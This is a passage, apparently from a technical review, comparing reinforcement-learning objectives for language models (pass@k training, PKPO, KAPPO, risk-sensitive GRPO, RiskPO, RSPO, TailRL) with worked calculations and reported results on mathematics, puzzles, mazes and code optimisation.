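| 3 | +1.29 / −0.77 | +0.28 / −0.17 |
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.12 / −0.12 |
| 5 | +0.77 / −1.29 | 0 / 0 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | 0 / 0 |

When six of eight answers are right, every group of four contains at least one right answer. All the groups therefore score 1, and a model trained for four attempts learns nothing from the problem. GRPO still gives a strong signal, with half of it raising the probability of the six right answers and half lowering the probability of the two wrong ones.

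In each row where both methods have a signal, the advantages of right and wrong answers are in the same ratio under both. With two passes, that ratio is three to one. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that this always holds, because the advantages that Chen and colleagues compute are GRPO's multiplied by a single factor for each problem, here 0.30. After averaging over all groups, every wrong answer to a problem has the same negative advantage, so it ends up with no credit for sharing a group with a right answer or for differing from other wrong answers. If pass@k training makes a model's attempts more varied, it must do so indirectly, for example by giving less weight to problems that the model already solves.

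The common factor is also never greater than 1. For large samples, Thrampoulidis and colleagues find that this method maximises $\frac{2}{k}\arcsin\sqrt{\text{pass@}k}$. At $k=8$, that objective gives a weight of 3.5 to a problem with $p=0.01$, 0.97 at $p=0.1$ and 0.125 at $p=0.5$, compared with 10, 3.3 and 2 for GRPO. The method emphasises hard problems by cutting their weight much less than that of easier ones. Because all the weights shrink, training slows down as $k$ grows. Chen and colleagues largely fixed this by raising the learning rate, so some of the difference between two values of $k$ at the same learning rate comes from step size.

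Chen and colleagues also add up the sizes of all the advantages on a problem to see where training concentrates. With 32 attempts, they report a peak at 50% accuracy for pass@1 and at 25% for pass@8. But their formula gives a peak at 12.5% (4 passes in 32) for pass@8, and at 25% for pass@4. The correction strengthens their point that a larger $k$ shifts training toward harder problems.

Walder and Karkhanis transform the rewards instead, and don't divide by a standard deviation. In their method, PKPO, each attempt receives the best mark in each group it belongs to, averaged over all 70 groups, with a zero for the groups it isn't in. In the case of two passes, a right answer belongs to half of the groups and all of those pass, so it gets 0.5. A wrong answer belongs to 25 passing groups out of 70, so it gets 0.357. For $n$ attempts with $c$ passes, the general formula is

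$$r_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{k}{n} & \text{if attempt } i \text{ passes,}\\[2ex] \dfrac{k}{n}\left(1-\dbinom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\dbinom{n-1}{k-1}\right) & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

They prove that these rewards give an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient, meaning that over many repetitions the errors average out to zero.

The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 0.143 in this case. With $k=1$, the formula gives 1/8 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a gap of 0.125. At $k=4$, the gap widens to 0.286 if only one attempt passes and narrows to 0.057 if three pass. PKPO therefore strengthens the signal on the hardest problems in absolute terms, which the normalised advantages of Chen and colleagues never do.

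Rewards that are all positive make training noisy, because each update makes wrong answers more likely as well as right ones, and only the average over many updates separates them. Subtracting a baseline usually reduces this noise, but a careless choice would introduce a bias here, since each transformed reward depends on all the attempts. Walder and Karkhanis mostly use a baseline that compares each group's best score with what it would have been without the attempt being rewarded. An attempt then gets credit only in groups where it is the sole pass. With two passes in eight attempts, each right answer is the sole pass in 20 of the 70 possible groups of four, so its value is 0.286, and wrong answers get zero. With six passes, every group of four has at least two right answers, so no attempt gets credit.

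*Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* had already used this baseline for the special case where all the attempts form a single group. A problem then contributes only when exactly one of the $k$ attempts passes, which is most likely when the success rate $p$ is $1/k$. At $k=4$, this happens 42% of the time if $p=0.25$ but only 5% if $p=0.75$. Averaging over many smaller groups makes the signal less sparse.

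### The same effect through the drift penalty

The weight formula describes a single training step. For training that also penalises drift from the starting model, Matrenok and colleagues derived the optimal policy, which shows where training ends. As explained earlier, maximising pass@k with the same penalty strength $\beta$ on every problem is equivalent to maximising pass@1 with a penalty strength of $\beta/\big(k(1-p^*)^{k-1}\big)$ on each problem, where $p^*$ is the final success rate on that problem. The equivalent penalty is stronger on easy problems and weaker on hard ones.

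They also give an equation that links the final success rate to the starting rate $p_0$:

$$k\,(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta\,\log\frac{p^*(1-p_0)}{p_0(1-p^*)}.$$

The left side is the weight formula evaluated at the end of training. Solving the equation numerically for $\beta=0.5$ shows how large the shift can be.

| Starting success rate | Final rate, k = 1 | Final rate, k = 4 | Effective penalty, k = 4 |
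|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 2.2 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 18 |

On a problem that the starting model solves once in a hundred tries, training for four attempts ends with more than three times the success rate that pass@1 training reaches. On a problem it solves four times in five, training for four attempts barely changes the success rate. The penalty is weaker than 0.5 only on quite hard problems, those whose final success rate stays below 0.37. Even a problem that starts at 0.10 ends above that threshold.

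Instead of changing the penalty, a trainer can reach the same optimum by multiplying the reward for a pass by $k(1-p^*)^{k-1}$. Both calculations need only an estimate of how often the starting model solves each problem, which the trainer can make once, in advance. Matrenok and colleagues used this idea to build KAPPO. It samples only one new attempt per problem at each step, but for $k=2$ and $k=4$ it performed about as well as PKPO on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and the initial estimates took at most 5% of training time. Because KAPPO never compares one attempt with another, this result supports the view that pass@k training works mainly by redistributing effort among problems.

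The theory is limited because it assumes that training can adjust the model's behaviour on each problem separately and that developers use a drift penalty, which many now leave out. Matrenok and colleagues found a similar pattern on programming tasks without the penalty, which suggests that the redistribution doesn't depend on it. The initial estimates are also least reliable on the problems that matter most, because a small sample may contain no successes when the true success rate is one in a hundred.

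### Problems the model almost never solves

*Pass@k Metric for RLVR* (Yu, 2025) derives the same weight formula and concludes that pass@k is a useful diagnostic but a poor training objective. Yu points out that, on any given problem, pass@k has no search direction of its own and only rescales the gradient of pass@1. When $p$ is close to 0, the weight is close to its maximum of $k$, but it multiplies a gradient estimate that is usually zero. With a success rate of one in a thousand and 16 attempts, more than 98% of steps on that problem contain no pass. When $p$ is close to 1, the weight vanishes and pass@k nearly equals pass@1, so the model learns little from the several samples drawn.

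Yu also considers the variety of a model's solutions. Suppose a problem has two families of correct solutions, and the model produces the second with probability below $\epsilon$. The chance that the second appears among $k$ attempts is at most about $k\epsilon$, or 0.8% for $\epsilon=0.001$ and $k=8$. Each update in which it doesn't appear makes the first family more likely. Yu therefore recommends measuring pass@k to see whether a model can find solutions that it doesn't yet produce reliably, and training it with methods that directly encourage exploration.

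The point about $p$ near 0 is correct, but it applies equally to pass@1, whose weight of 1 also multiplies zero. It shows that pass@k can't produce a first success, but gives no reason to prefer pass@1. Near $p=1$, the vanishing weight lets pass@k free up effort for other problems. The objection about the compute needed for sampling is also weaker than it seems, since GRPO already draws a group of attempts for each problem and KAPPO needs only one.

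The weight matters for problems between the two extremes. A problem with a success rate of 0.05 yields at least one pass in 16 attempts 56% of the time, and the objective determines how much that pass counts. In the image-classification test by Tajwar and colleagues, MaxRL and ordinary reinforcement learning had equally sparse successes to learn from but weighted them differently. MaxRL made steady progress while ordinary reinforcement learning barely improved, which suggests that rescaling alone can determine whether a model learns.

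Yu's remark about search directions also applies only to a single problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* points out that the directions can differ once they are averaged over many problems. Because a model uses the same parameters for every problem, progress on rarely solved problems might carry over to ones it has never solved. Consistent with this, Walder and Karkhanis report that pass@k training kept producing new solutions on a set of visual puzzles where pass@1 training stalled.

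A harder test supports Yu. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, collected mathematics problems that a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had failed 128 times out of 128, even with a generous length limit. Training on pass@k didn't make more of these problems solvable than ordinary training did, and performance got steadily worse as $k$ rose. Adding copies of the problems that included the opening of a human-written solution did help. Some attempts at those copies passed, which gave the model the first success that changing $k$ could not provide, and it then got better at the original problems too.

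Qu and colleagues attribute the decline at larger $k$ to pass@k giving part of the reward to wrong answers, which narrows the gap between right and wrong answers just when right ones are scarce. Whether the gap narrows depends on the estimator. When one attempt in eight passes, moving from $k=1$ to $k=4$ cuts the gap from 3.02 to 1.14 under the normalised advantages of Chen and colleagues, but more than doubles it under PKPO's rewards. Part of the decline may therefore come from smaller updates, which a higher learning rate could offset.

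Even where successes occur, emphasizing hard problems takes effort away from those of medium difficulty, where the signal is more dependable. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) compares the signal in each update with its noise, for pulls of the form $p(1-p)^{\alpha}$. Pass@k has this form with $\alpha=k$. If every problem carries the same amount of signal, the best exponent is 1, which is plain pass@1. Larger exponents help only if hard problems carry more signal. At a solve rate of 0.5, an exponent of 3 requires them to carry at least 2.25 times as much as the average problem.

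## Objectives that set the risk attitude directly

Choosing the number of attempts, $k$, changes a trainer's attitude to risk only as a side effect. A trainer can also choose the attitude outright, by applying a utility function to the scores. Jiang and colleagues did this with exponential utility, which Howard and Matheson had applied to sequential decisions in 1972. For each problem, the objective is

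$$J_\beta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta r}\big],$$

where $r$ is the score of one attempt and $\beta$ sets the attitude. When $\beta$ is close to 0, $J_\beta$ is the average score. As $\beta$ goes to plus infinity it approaches the best score the policy can produce, and as $\beta$ goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst. In between, $J_\beta$ is the sure score that the objective values as highly as the gamble. For a coin flip between 0 and 1, the sure score is 0.83 at $\beta=4$ and 0.17 at $\beta=-4$.

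Training on this objective requires a change to only one line of GRPO. In RS-GRPO (risk-sensitive GRPO), answer $i$ in a group of $N$ has the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\frac{e^{\beta r_i}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} e^{\beta r_j}} - 1\right),$$

with no division by the standard deviation. With graded scores and a large $\beta$, the few best answers in a group get large positive advantages and all the others get similar small negative ones.

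### Getting stuck on a second-best option

Jiang and colleagues argue that language models need a risk-seeking objective because pretraining makes them strongly favor certain solutions. They illustrate this with a simulated choice among 100 options, each with a fixed score. The best option scores 1.0, and a separate peak scores 0.6. The policy started concentrated on the 0.6 peak. During training, it stayed there when $\beta$ was below 4 and moved to the best option when $\beta$ was 4 or more.

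An example with invented numbers shows the reason. Suppose a policy picks an option worth 0.6 with probability 0.90, one worth 0 with probability 0.09, and the best one, worth 1, with probability 0.01. The average score is 0.55, so ordinary training gives the best option an advantage of 0.45 and the middling one only 0.05. But the policy picks the middling option 90 times as often, so that option gets ten times the total push over many samples. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the best option loses probability even though it has the largest advantage. It still loses probability at $\beta=2$. At $\beta=4$, the advantages are 1.04 for the best option and 0.01 for the middling one, so the two pushes are about equal and the best option starts to gain.

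Jiang and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. If some option scores between the worst and the best, an ordinary update lowers the probability of the best option for some policies. A $\beta$ above $\log(1/\pi^*)/\Delta$ is enough to guarantee that the update raises it, where $\pi^*$ is the probability of the best option and $\Delta$ is its lead over the second best. In the three-option example that bound is 11.5, which is much higher than necessary.

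They also prove that beyond some point a larger $\beta$ slows learning. The best option's advantage can't exceed $(1/\pi^*-1)/\beta$, so once the advantage is near that ceiling, doubling $\beta$ halves it. These results describe exact updates, averaged over everything the policy might do. In practice, a batch of 16 samples contains an option with probability 0.01 only about 15% of the time, and no value of $\beta$ helps in the other batches.

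### The same objective with scores of 0 and 1

The trap needs an option with an intermediate score, which pass/fail marking doesn't provide. On a single pass/fail problem, an exact ordinary update always raises the total probability of the right answers. A rare right answer can still lose probability to a common one, but changing $\beta$ doesn't prevent that, because it multiplies all the advantages on the problem by the same factor. The simulation therefore can't explain what RS-GRPO does on pass/fail mathematics problems.

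With these marks, the objective for a problem with success rate $p$ becomes

$$J_\beta(p) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+p\,(e^{\beta}-1)\big),$$

and its derivative gives the weight on that problem's gradient:

$$\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\beta\,\big(1+p\,(e^{\beta}-1)\big)}.$$

For positive $\beta$, the objective rises with $p$ but flattens out, so hard problems get more weight than easy ones, as under pass@k.

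| Success rate | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 8.7 | 12.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.0000008 |

With exponential utility at $\beta=4$, a problem with a success rate of 0.1 gets about eight times the weight of one with a rate of 0.9, compared with nearly five million times under pass@8. So exponential utility leaves some signal on problems that the model usually solves, which Jiang and colleagues name as one of its advantages over pass@k training.

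For large $\beta$, the weight is close to $1/(\beta p)$, the maximum likelihood weight divided by $\beta$, except at very low success rates. So with pass/fail marks, moving toward the "maximum reward" end of the scale approaches maximum likelihood with ever smaller steps. At the limit itself, the objective equals 1 for every policy with a nonzero success rate, so raising that rate doesn't increase the objective.

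The flattening also means that the objective favors even success rates across problems. At $\beta=4$, a model that solves every problem half the time scores 0.83, while one that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest scores 0.50. Negative values of $\beta$, which make the objective risk-averse, have the opposite effect. At $\beta=-4$, a problem with a success rate of 0.1 gets a weight of 0.27 and one with a success rate of 0.9 gets a weight of 2.1, so training concentrates on easy problems.

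### Results on mathematics benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues trained five models with 16 answers per problem and no drift penalty, and skipped problems whose answers all passed or all failed. They tested the models on MATH500 and five sets of 30 or 40 competition problems. The table shows average pass@1 and pass@32 in percent for some of these runs. The middle column is for Chen and colleagues' pass@k training, with $k=4$.

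| Model and training set | GRPO | Pass@4 training | RS-GRPO (β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepMath | 21.4 / 37.5 | 20.9 / 41.2 | 21.3 / 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 26.6 / 45.3 | 26.3 / 49.8 | 28.6 / 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 24.5 / 40.0 | 24.4 / 45.8 | 26.4 / 44.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-12k | 27.7 / 48.1 | not tested | 30.3 / 53.1 |

RS-GRPO raised pass@32 by 3 to 5 points over GRPO in these runs and kept or improved pass@1. On the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@4 training scored slightly higher on pass@32 and about 2 points lower on pass@1. This is consistent with the weights, since pass@4 training gives almost no signal on problems that are nearly solved.

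The gains at 32 attempts came mostly from hard problems. On the five competition sets, 8% of problems had no correct answers under GRPO but a success rate of up to 0.4 under RS-GRPO, while 3% showed the reverse. RS-GRPO did slightly worse on easy problems, lowering 3% from a perfect success rate to one between 0.6 and 1 and raising 1% from that range to perfect. It also produced more distinct final answers, which Jiang and colleagues interpret as a sign of more varied reasoning. But each of these problems has one right answer, so nearly all the additional answers must be wrong.

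With very many attempts, the results varied by model. For three of the five models, GRPO fell below the untrained model beyond about 256 attempts, while RS-GRPO, here with $\beta=8$, stayed above it. For Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RS-GRPO also failed to beat the untrained model at large $k$.

Raising $\beta$ increased the number of training problems that the model solved at least once but slowed the growth of its average score. Jiang and colleagues chose $\beta=2$ as the best compromise. They also tried starting with a high $\beta$ and lowering it, switching to optimizing the average score partway through training, and using larger values of $\beta$ for harder problems. None of these gave better pass@1 than a fixed $\beta$ of 2.

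### A risk-averse objective with the same aim

At almost the same time, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) recommended the opposite attitude in *RiskPO*. They report that their objective, which they call risk-averse, leads to more exploration, and that a risk-seeking version does worse.

A single 0/1 mark has no lower tail to protect, so Ren and colleagues put five problems in a bundle and add up the marks. Ten answers to each problem make ten bundles, with every answer used once. The objective gives the lowest fifth of bundle scores one and a half times the normal weight and ignores the highest fifth. Suppose the lower cut-off is at 2 passes and the upper one at 4. Every answer in a bundle then gets the same advantage, which by their formula is 0 if the bundle has 4 or 5 passes, −1 if it has 3, −2 if it has 2, −3.5 if it has 1 and −5 if it has none.

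They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and averaged pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks. RiskPO scored 46.7%, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for DAPO, an improved variant of GRPO. Some of the differences come from very few problems. The lead over DAPO on the 2024 AIME, 33.3% to 26.6%, is two problems out of 30. On two larger and easier benchmarks, RiskPO averaged 68.3% and GRPO 66.6%. Without bundling, RiskPO's average on these two dropped to 65.8%, below GRPO's.

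For comparison, Ren and colleagues trained a risk-seeking version that put the extra weight on the highest bundle scores and ignored the lowest. It was ahead for the first 50 steps, but after that it improved only from 52% to 54% on the MATH benchmark, while the risk-averse version reached 56%. The risk-seeking version's entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability, fell sharply, while the risk-averse version's levelled off.

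The two papers disagree less than their labels suggest, because the labels refer to different gambles. Jiang and colleagues' objective seeks risk in the score of one attempt at a given problem, while Ren and colleagues' avoids risk in the total score over several problems, whose lower tail they identify with problems the model hasn't mastered. With pass/fail marks, seeking risk on each problem produces an objective that is averse to uneven success across problems, as the comparison of 0.83 with 0.50 showed. Both objectives are therefore meant to shift learning towards hard problems. Ren and colleagues found it harmful to reward high totals over several problems, but Jiang and colleagues recommend a different objective.

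However, random bundles don't achieve that shift by themselves. Each mark in a bundle comes from a randomly drawn problem, so its probability of being a pass is pass@1. A bundle of five contains at most one pass 19% of the time, whether the model solves every problem half the time or always solves half of them. Any objective computed from bundle scores therefore depends only on pass@1, and a problem's average weight doesn't depend on how hard it is. The exponential objective avoids this because it takes the logarithm separately for each problem before averaging. Bundling problems of similar difficulty would have a comparable effect.

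RiskPO's gains probably have other sources. It doesn't divide by each problem's standard deviation, so it drops the extra weight that GRPO puts on problems the model almost always solves. Its advantages are also never positive, so training can only lower the probability of the answers it samples, which tends to keep probability spread out. Ren and colleagues offer a proof that their objective slows the loss of entropy, but the proof treats the score as continuous and considers single answers instead of bundles.

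### Objectives for graded scores

When scores are graded, a model's attitude to risk also affects which answers to a single problem it prefers. Zhang and colleagues designed RSPO (risk-seeking policy optimization) to train directly for the best of $k$ scores without "hitchhiking". This is their name for the credit that poor attempts get when every attempt in a group receives the group's best score.

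RSPO instead rewards an attempt for what it adds to the others. Its weight is approximately

$$k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; r - M_{k-1})\big],$$

where $M_{k-1}$ is the best score among $k-1$ other attempts. If $k=4$ and the other attempts always score 0.6, an attempt that scores 0.5 gets nothing, one that scores 0.7 gets 0.4, and one that scores 1.0 gets 1.6. With pass/fail marks, this reduces to the pass@k weight for right answers and zero for wrong ones.

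In tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, RSPO beat the group-reward method on every benchmark, and the group-reward method got worse as $k$ grew. RSPO models tended to do best when trained with the same $k$ used in the test. On the 2024 AIME, training with $k=1$ gave the best pass@1 and training with $k=8$ gave the best pass@8.

Zhang and colleagues regard the absence of negative weights as a source of stability. Jiang and colleagues found that Walder and Karkhanis's method lost entropy quickly and scored below GRPO, and they attribute this to the same property. The two findings are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. A larger $k$ preserved more entropy within RSPO, where no setting has negative weights, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared a method without negative weights to methods that have them.

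Zhang and colleagues also tested graded scores, giving a wrong answer 0 and a right answer between 0.5 and 1, with shorter right answers scoring higher. The results followed the same pattern as with pass/fail marks. A reward like this can make the best-of-$k$ objective favour short, unreliable answers. Suppose long answers are right 90% of the time and score 0.5 when right, while short ones are right 40% of the time and score 0.95 when right. With one attempt, long answers have the higher average score, 0.45 to 0.38. If only the better of two attempts counts, short answers have the higher average, 0.61 to 0.50.

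RSPO requires the trainer to choose $k$ in advance. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, remove that choice by extending maximum likelihood to graded scores. For every threshold $\tau$ between 0 and 1, they take the probability $p(\tau)$ that an attempt scores above it, and maximise

$$\int_0^1 \log p(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

Without the logarithm, the integral would be the average score. The logarithm gives each threshold the weight $1/p(\tau)$, so the levels the model rarely reaches count most. With pass/fail marks, every threshold describes the same event and the objective becomes $\log p$, as in MaxRL. For graded scores, the objective's gradient is the sum of the best-of-$k$ gradients over all $k$, each divided by $k$.

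To estimate this, the method (TailRL) divides the credit for each threshold equally among the attempts that clear it. Suppose four attempts score 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Three of them share the credit for the lower half of the scale, and the best attempt gets all the credit for the upper half. The best attempt receives 0.67 in total, and the two middling ones receive 0.17 each. After subtracting the group's mean of 0.25, only the best attempt has a positive advantage. In ordinary training, the middling attempts would have an advantage of zero because their scores equal the average.

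The clearest test was a programming task in which a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, had to rewrite slow C++ programs. A correct program scored its speed-up over the original, and an incorrect one scored 0, so copying the original always scored 1. At the start, 74.4% of attempts were incorrect, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, soon taught the model to copy, with more than 98% of attempts correct and an average score just under 1. With TailRL, the model wrote more incorrect programs but reached an average score of 2.92. The best of 1,024 attempts was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original with TailRL, and no faster with the other two methods.

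Ordinary training can produce cautious behaviour even though its objective is neutral about risk. A trainer who maximises the average score should prefer 2.92 to 1, so GRPO and RLOO did badly by their own standard. Like the policy on the 0.6 peak, they got stuck on a safe option that scored well early on, in this case copying, and never sampled enough good rewrites to leave it.

This advantage depends on good attempts being rare. Ramasubramanian and colleagues also trained models to find the shortest path through a maze, starting from success rates between about 1% and 0.01%. TailRL, GRPO and RLOO did about equally well at the higher rates, but only TailRL learned reliably at the lowest rate. On a task of clicking the right element in a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but a 3-billion-parameter model trained with TailRL did as well with 8 attempts as the RLOO model did with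 1,024.

### When only the best result matters

In some tasks, only the best result matters, not the average. *Deep symbolic regression* (Petersen et al., 2019) used "risk-seeking policy gradients" to search for a mathematical expression that fits a set of data. Thousands of bad candidates do little harm in such a search because they can be discarded.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply the idea to language models. They train a model on a single open problem, such as improving a mathematical bound or speeding up a program, and keep only the best solution it finds. Their objective is the exponential one without the factor $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ doesn't shrink the updates as it would with that factor. They adjust $\beta$ during training because a high value makes early training unstable, while a low value barely distinguishes solutions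 once improvements become small. If two solutions differ in score by 0.01, $\beta=2$ gives the better one only 2% more weight, whereas $\beta=100$ gives it 2.7 times as much.

They repeated one task, writing a fast program for a graphics processor, with different parts of the method removed to see which ones mattered. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Starts from earlier solutions | Best time (µs) |
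|---|---|---|
| Exponential, adjusted β | yes | 1,203 |
| Exponential, β = 2 | yes | 1,484 |
| Average score | yes | 1,986 |
| No training | yes | 2,061 |
| Exponential, adjusted β | no | 5,274 |
| Average score | no | 5,329 |

The risk-seeking objective made a large difference when the model could build on its earlier solutions, but almost none when it started from scratch each time. Each row gives the best program from a single configuration, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues note that more tuning might improve the weaker ones. Their method also needs graded scores.

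Even in this setting, seeking risk doesn't keep a model's solutions varied. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) sorted the correct solutions to four mathematical problems by the type of algorithm they used. Under the exponential objective, the entropy of that mix fell to 0.65 bits within a few rounds of training, below the 1 bit that an even split between two types would give. They then trained five small add-ons to the same model and gave a bonus to solutions on which the five disagreed most. This kept the average entropy at about 1.42 bits and improved the best score on three of the four problems.

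## What experiments found when models were trained for one attempt and for several

Training for a single attempt tends to make a model better at one try and worse at hundreds. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained counterpart. Two models with strong competition results, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, were nearly 30% ahead of their base models at first but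 also fell behind as the number of attempts increased.

A trained model can fall behind in this way only if training lowered its success rate on some problems while raising the average, as on Yang's two competition problems. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern within a training run, where pass@1 rose while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Researchers call this sharpening, because training concentrates probability on solutions the model could already find.

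The sampling settings may exaggerate the loss. Yue and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 and, at each step, excluded the least likely next words, which together make up the last 5% of the probability. Under these settings, a route that training has made rare can disappear from the samples, even if the model would still take it occasionally without the cut-off.

Matrenok and colleagues found similar sharpening on newer problems. They trained two models, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen3 4B, on older competition mathematics and tested them on the 2026 AIME, which was held after both starting models were released. After single-attempt training, the trained models' lead over the starting models shrank as the number of attempts grew. On hard programming tasks, the starting model eventually matched the trained one.

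Sharpening can also be described token by token. SimKO, a method that Peng and colleagues proposed in October 2025, is meant to stop training from concentrating probability on the most likely next token. A small change per token can have a large effect on whole answers. If a solution has 20 points where the model could take another route, and it takes the most likely option 90% of the time at each, it takes that option every time in 12% of its answers. If training raises 90% to 99%, the share rises to 82%.

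Sharpening can appear with only a few attempts, but it doesn't affect every benchmark. Chen and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters for single attempts and tested it with eight samples per problem. On the easier half of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, pass@1 rose from 1.7% to 3.8% while pass@k fell from 14.4% to 4.0%. For nearly every problem, the trained model's eight samples were either all right or all wrong. On the 2024 AIME, the same training raised pass@k from 17.3% to 26.7%.

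Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR, as developers then practised it, did not give models new reasoning abilities. Their evidence comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, trained by early 2025, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning in general has this limit. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could expand the range of problems the trained model solves.

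### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts any correct final answer, however the model reached it, so some of the untrained models' successes that came only after many attempts may be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The chance that at least one guess is right is 12% with 128 blind guesses and 64% with 1,024.

The untrained model may also get more problems right by luck. A model that gives many different wrong answers is more likely to hit on the right number by chance than one that keeps repeating the same wrong answer. If training reduces the variety of wrong answers, it also reduces lucky hits, and pass@k falls without any loss of ability.

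Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked the reasoning behind right answers by hand. They chose the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the untrained model had solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had also solved 25, with at least one sound solution for 23. On the 2024 AIME, leaving out one ambiguous case, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

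Luck therefore seems to explain only a few of the untrained models' successes, and in these samples it gave them no advantage over the trained models. But the AIME check covers very few problems, and it shows only that at least one solution was sound, not how many were. The untrained models also overtook the trained ones in programming, which is stronger evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

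### Where training for one attempt stalls

Chen and colleagues compared training for one attempt with training for several on tasks including mazes, logic puzzles and competition mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, two Llama models, two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and an in-house model that accepts images. Each training step in the main runs used 128 problems and 32 answers per problem, with no drift penalty or entropy bonus.

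The most striking result came from mazes, each a square grid of text characters that the model had to solve by giving a string of moves from start to finish. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 40,000 mazes of four sizes and was tested on those sizes plus one smaller and three larger. After pass@1 training, it averaged 13.9% on pass@1 and 14.4% on pass@k, so further attempts barely helped. After pass@k training, it averaged 47.7% on pass@1 and 65.0% on pass@k.

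Much of that gain depended on how Chen and colleagues calculated the advantages. Their first version, which splits the answers into separate groups, reached 12.7% on pass@1 and 24.7% on pass@k. The second, which draws the groups at random, reached 16.8% and 26.7%. Only the third, which averages over every possible group, more than tripled pass@1. All three optimize the same objective, so the objective alone can't explain the gain.

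Walder and Karkhanis found a similar stall on easy puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, where a model must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. They sampled 16 attempts per puzzle and trained until the share of puzzles solved at least once stopped growing. The table gives the results, in percent, for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google.

| Training | Training puzzles solved at least once | Pass@1 on new puzzles | Pass@16 on new puzzles |
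|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 12 | 2.0 | 8.2 |
| k = 4 | 82 | 22.0 | 38.2 |
| k = 8 | 84 | 26.7 | 44.5 |
| All 16 attempts as one group | 22 | 6.0 | 10.2 |
| Entropy bonus | 25 | 4.0 | 8.9 |

Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, with pass@1 rising from 3.3% at $k=1$ to 29.7% at $k=8$. All the runs for a model began from the same weights, so at first they found right answers equally often. The difference must come from how training used those early successes. The estimation method mattered, as it did with the mazes, since treating all 16 attempts as one group did little better than pass@1 training.

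In these experiments, the model trained for one attempt did badly even when it had only one attempt, with a pass@1 of 2.0% compared with 26.7% for the model trained for several. Its score was low because training failed to reach the objective, as with the programs in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that copied their input, so the result is not evidence about whether the objective favours caution.

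Larger models may avoid such stalls. The next table gives results from Chen and colleagues on Enigmata, a collection of 36 kinds of logic puzzle, including ciphers, arithmetic and grids. For three of the models, it also gives averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems. Each cell shows pass@1 and then pass@k in percent, from eight samples per problem.

| Model and task | Before training | Pass@1 training | Pass@k training | Pass@k, then pass@1 |
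|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Enigmata | 4.7 / 10.1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 | 30.8 / 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Enigmata | 10.9 / 21.6 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 46.8 / 57.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Enigmata | 3.8 / 9.0 | 8.7 / 11.1 | 9.9 / 13.0 | 10.8 / 13.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 1.0 / 9.3 | 2.0 / 12.5 | 3.0 / 17.0 | 3.3 / 13.3 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B, mathematics | 12.6 / 35.1 | 21.2 / 48.7 | 20.9 / 52.9 | 24.2 / 52.2 |
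| R1-Distill-7B, mathematics | 24.6 / 54.9 | 28.8 / 57.6 | 29.0 / 60.9 | 31.4 / 58.6 |

The smaller Qwen model got much higher scores on both measures after pass@k training than after pass@1 training. A second stage of pass@1 training brought it to 30.8%, above the 22.7% that Chen and colleagues list for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger model from early 2025. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the choice of objective changed pass@1 by less than a point.

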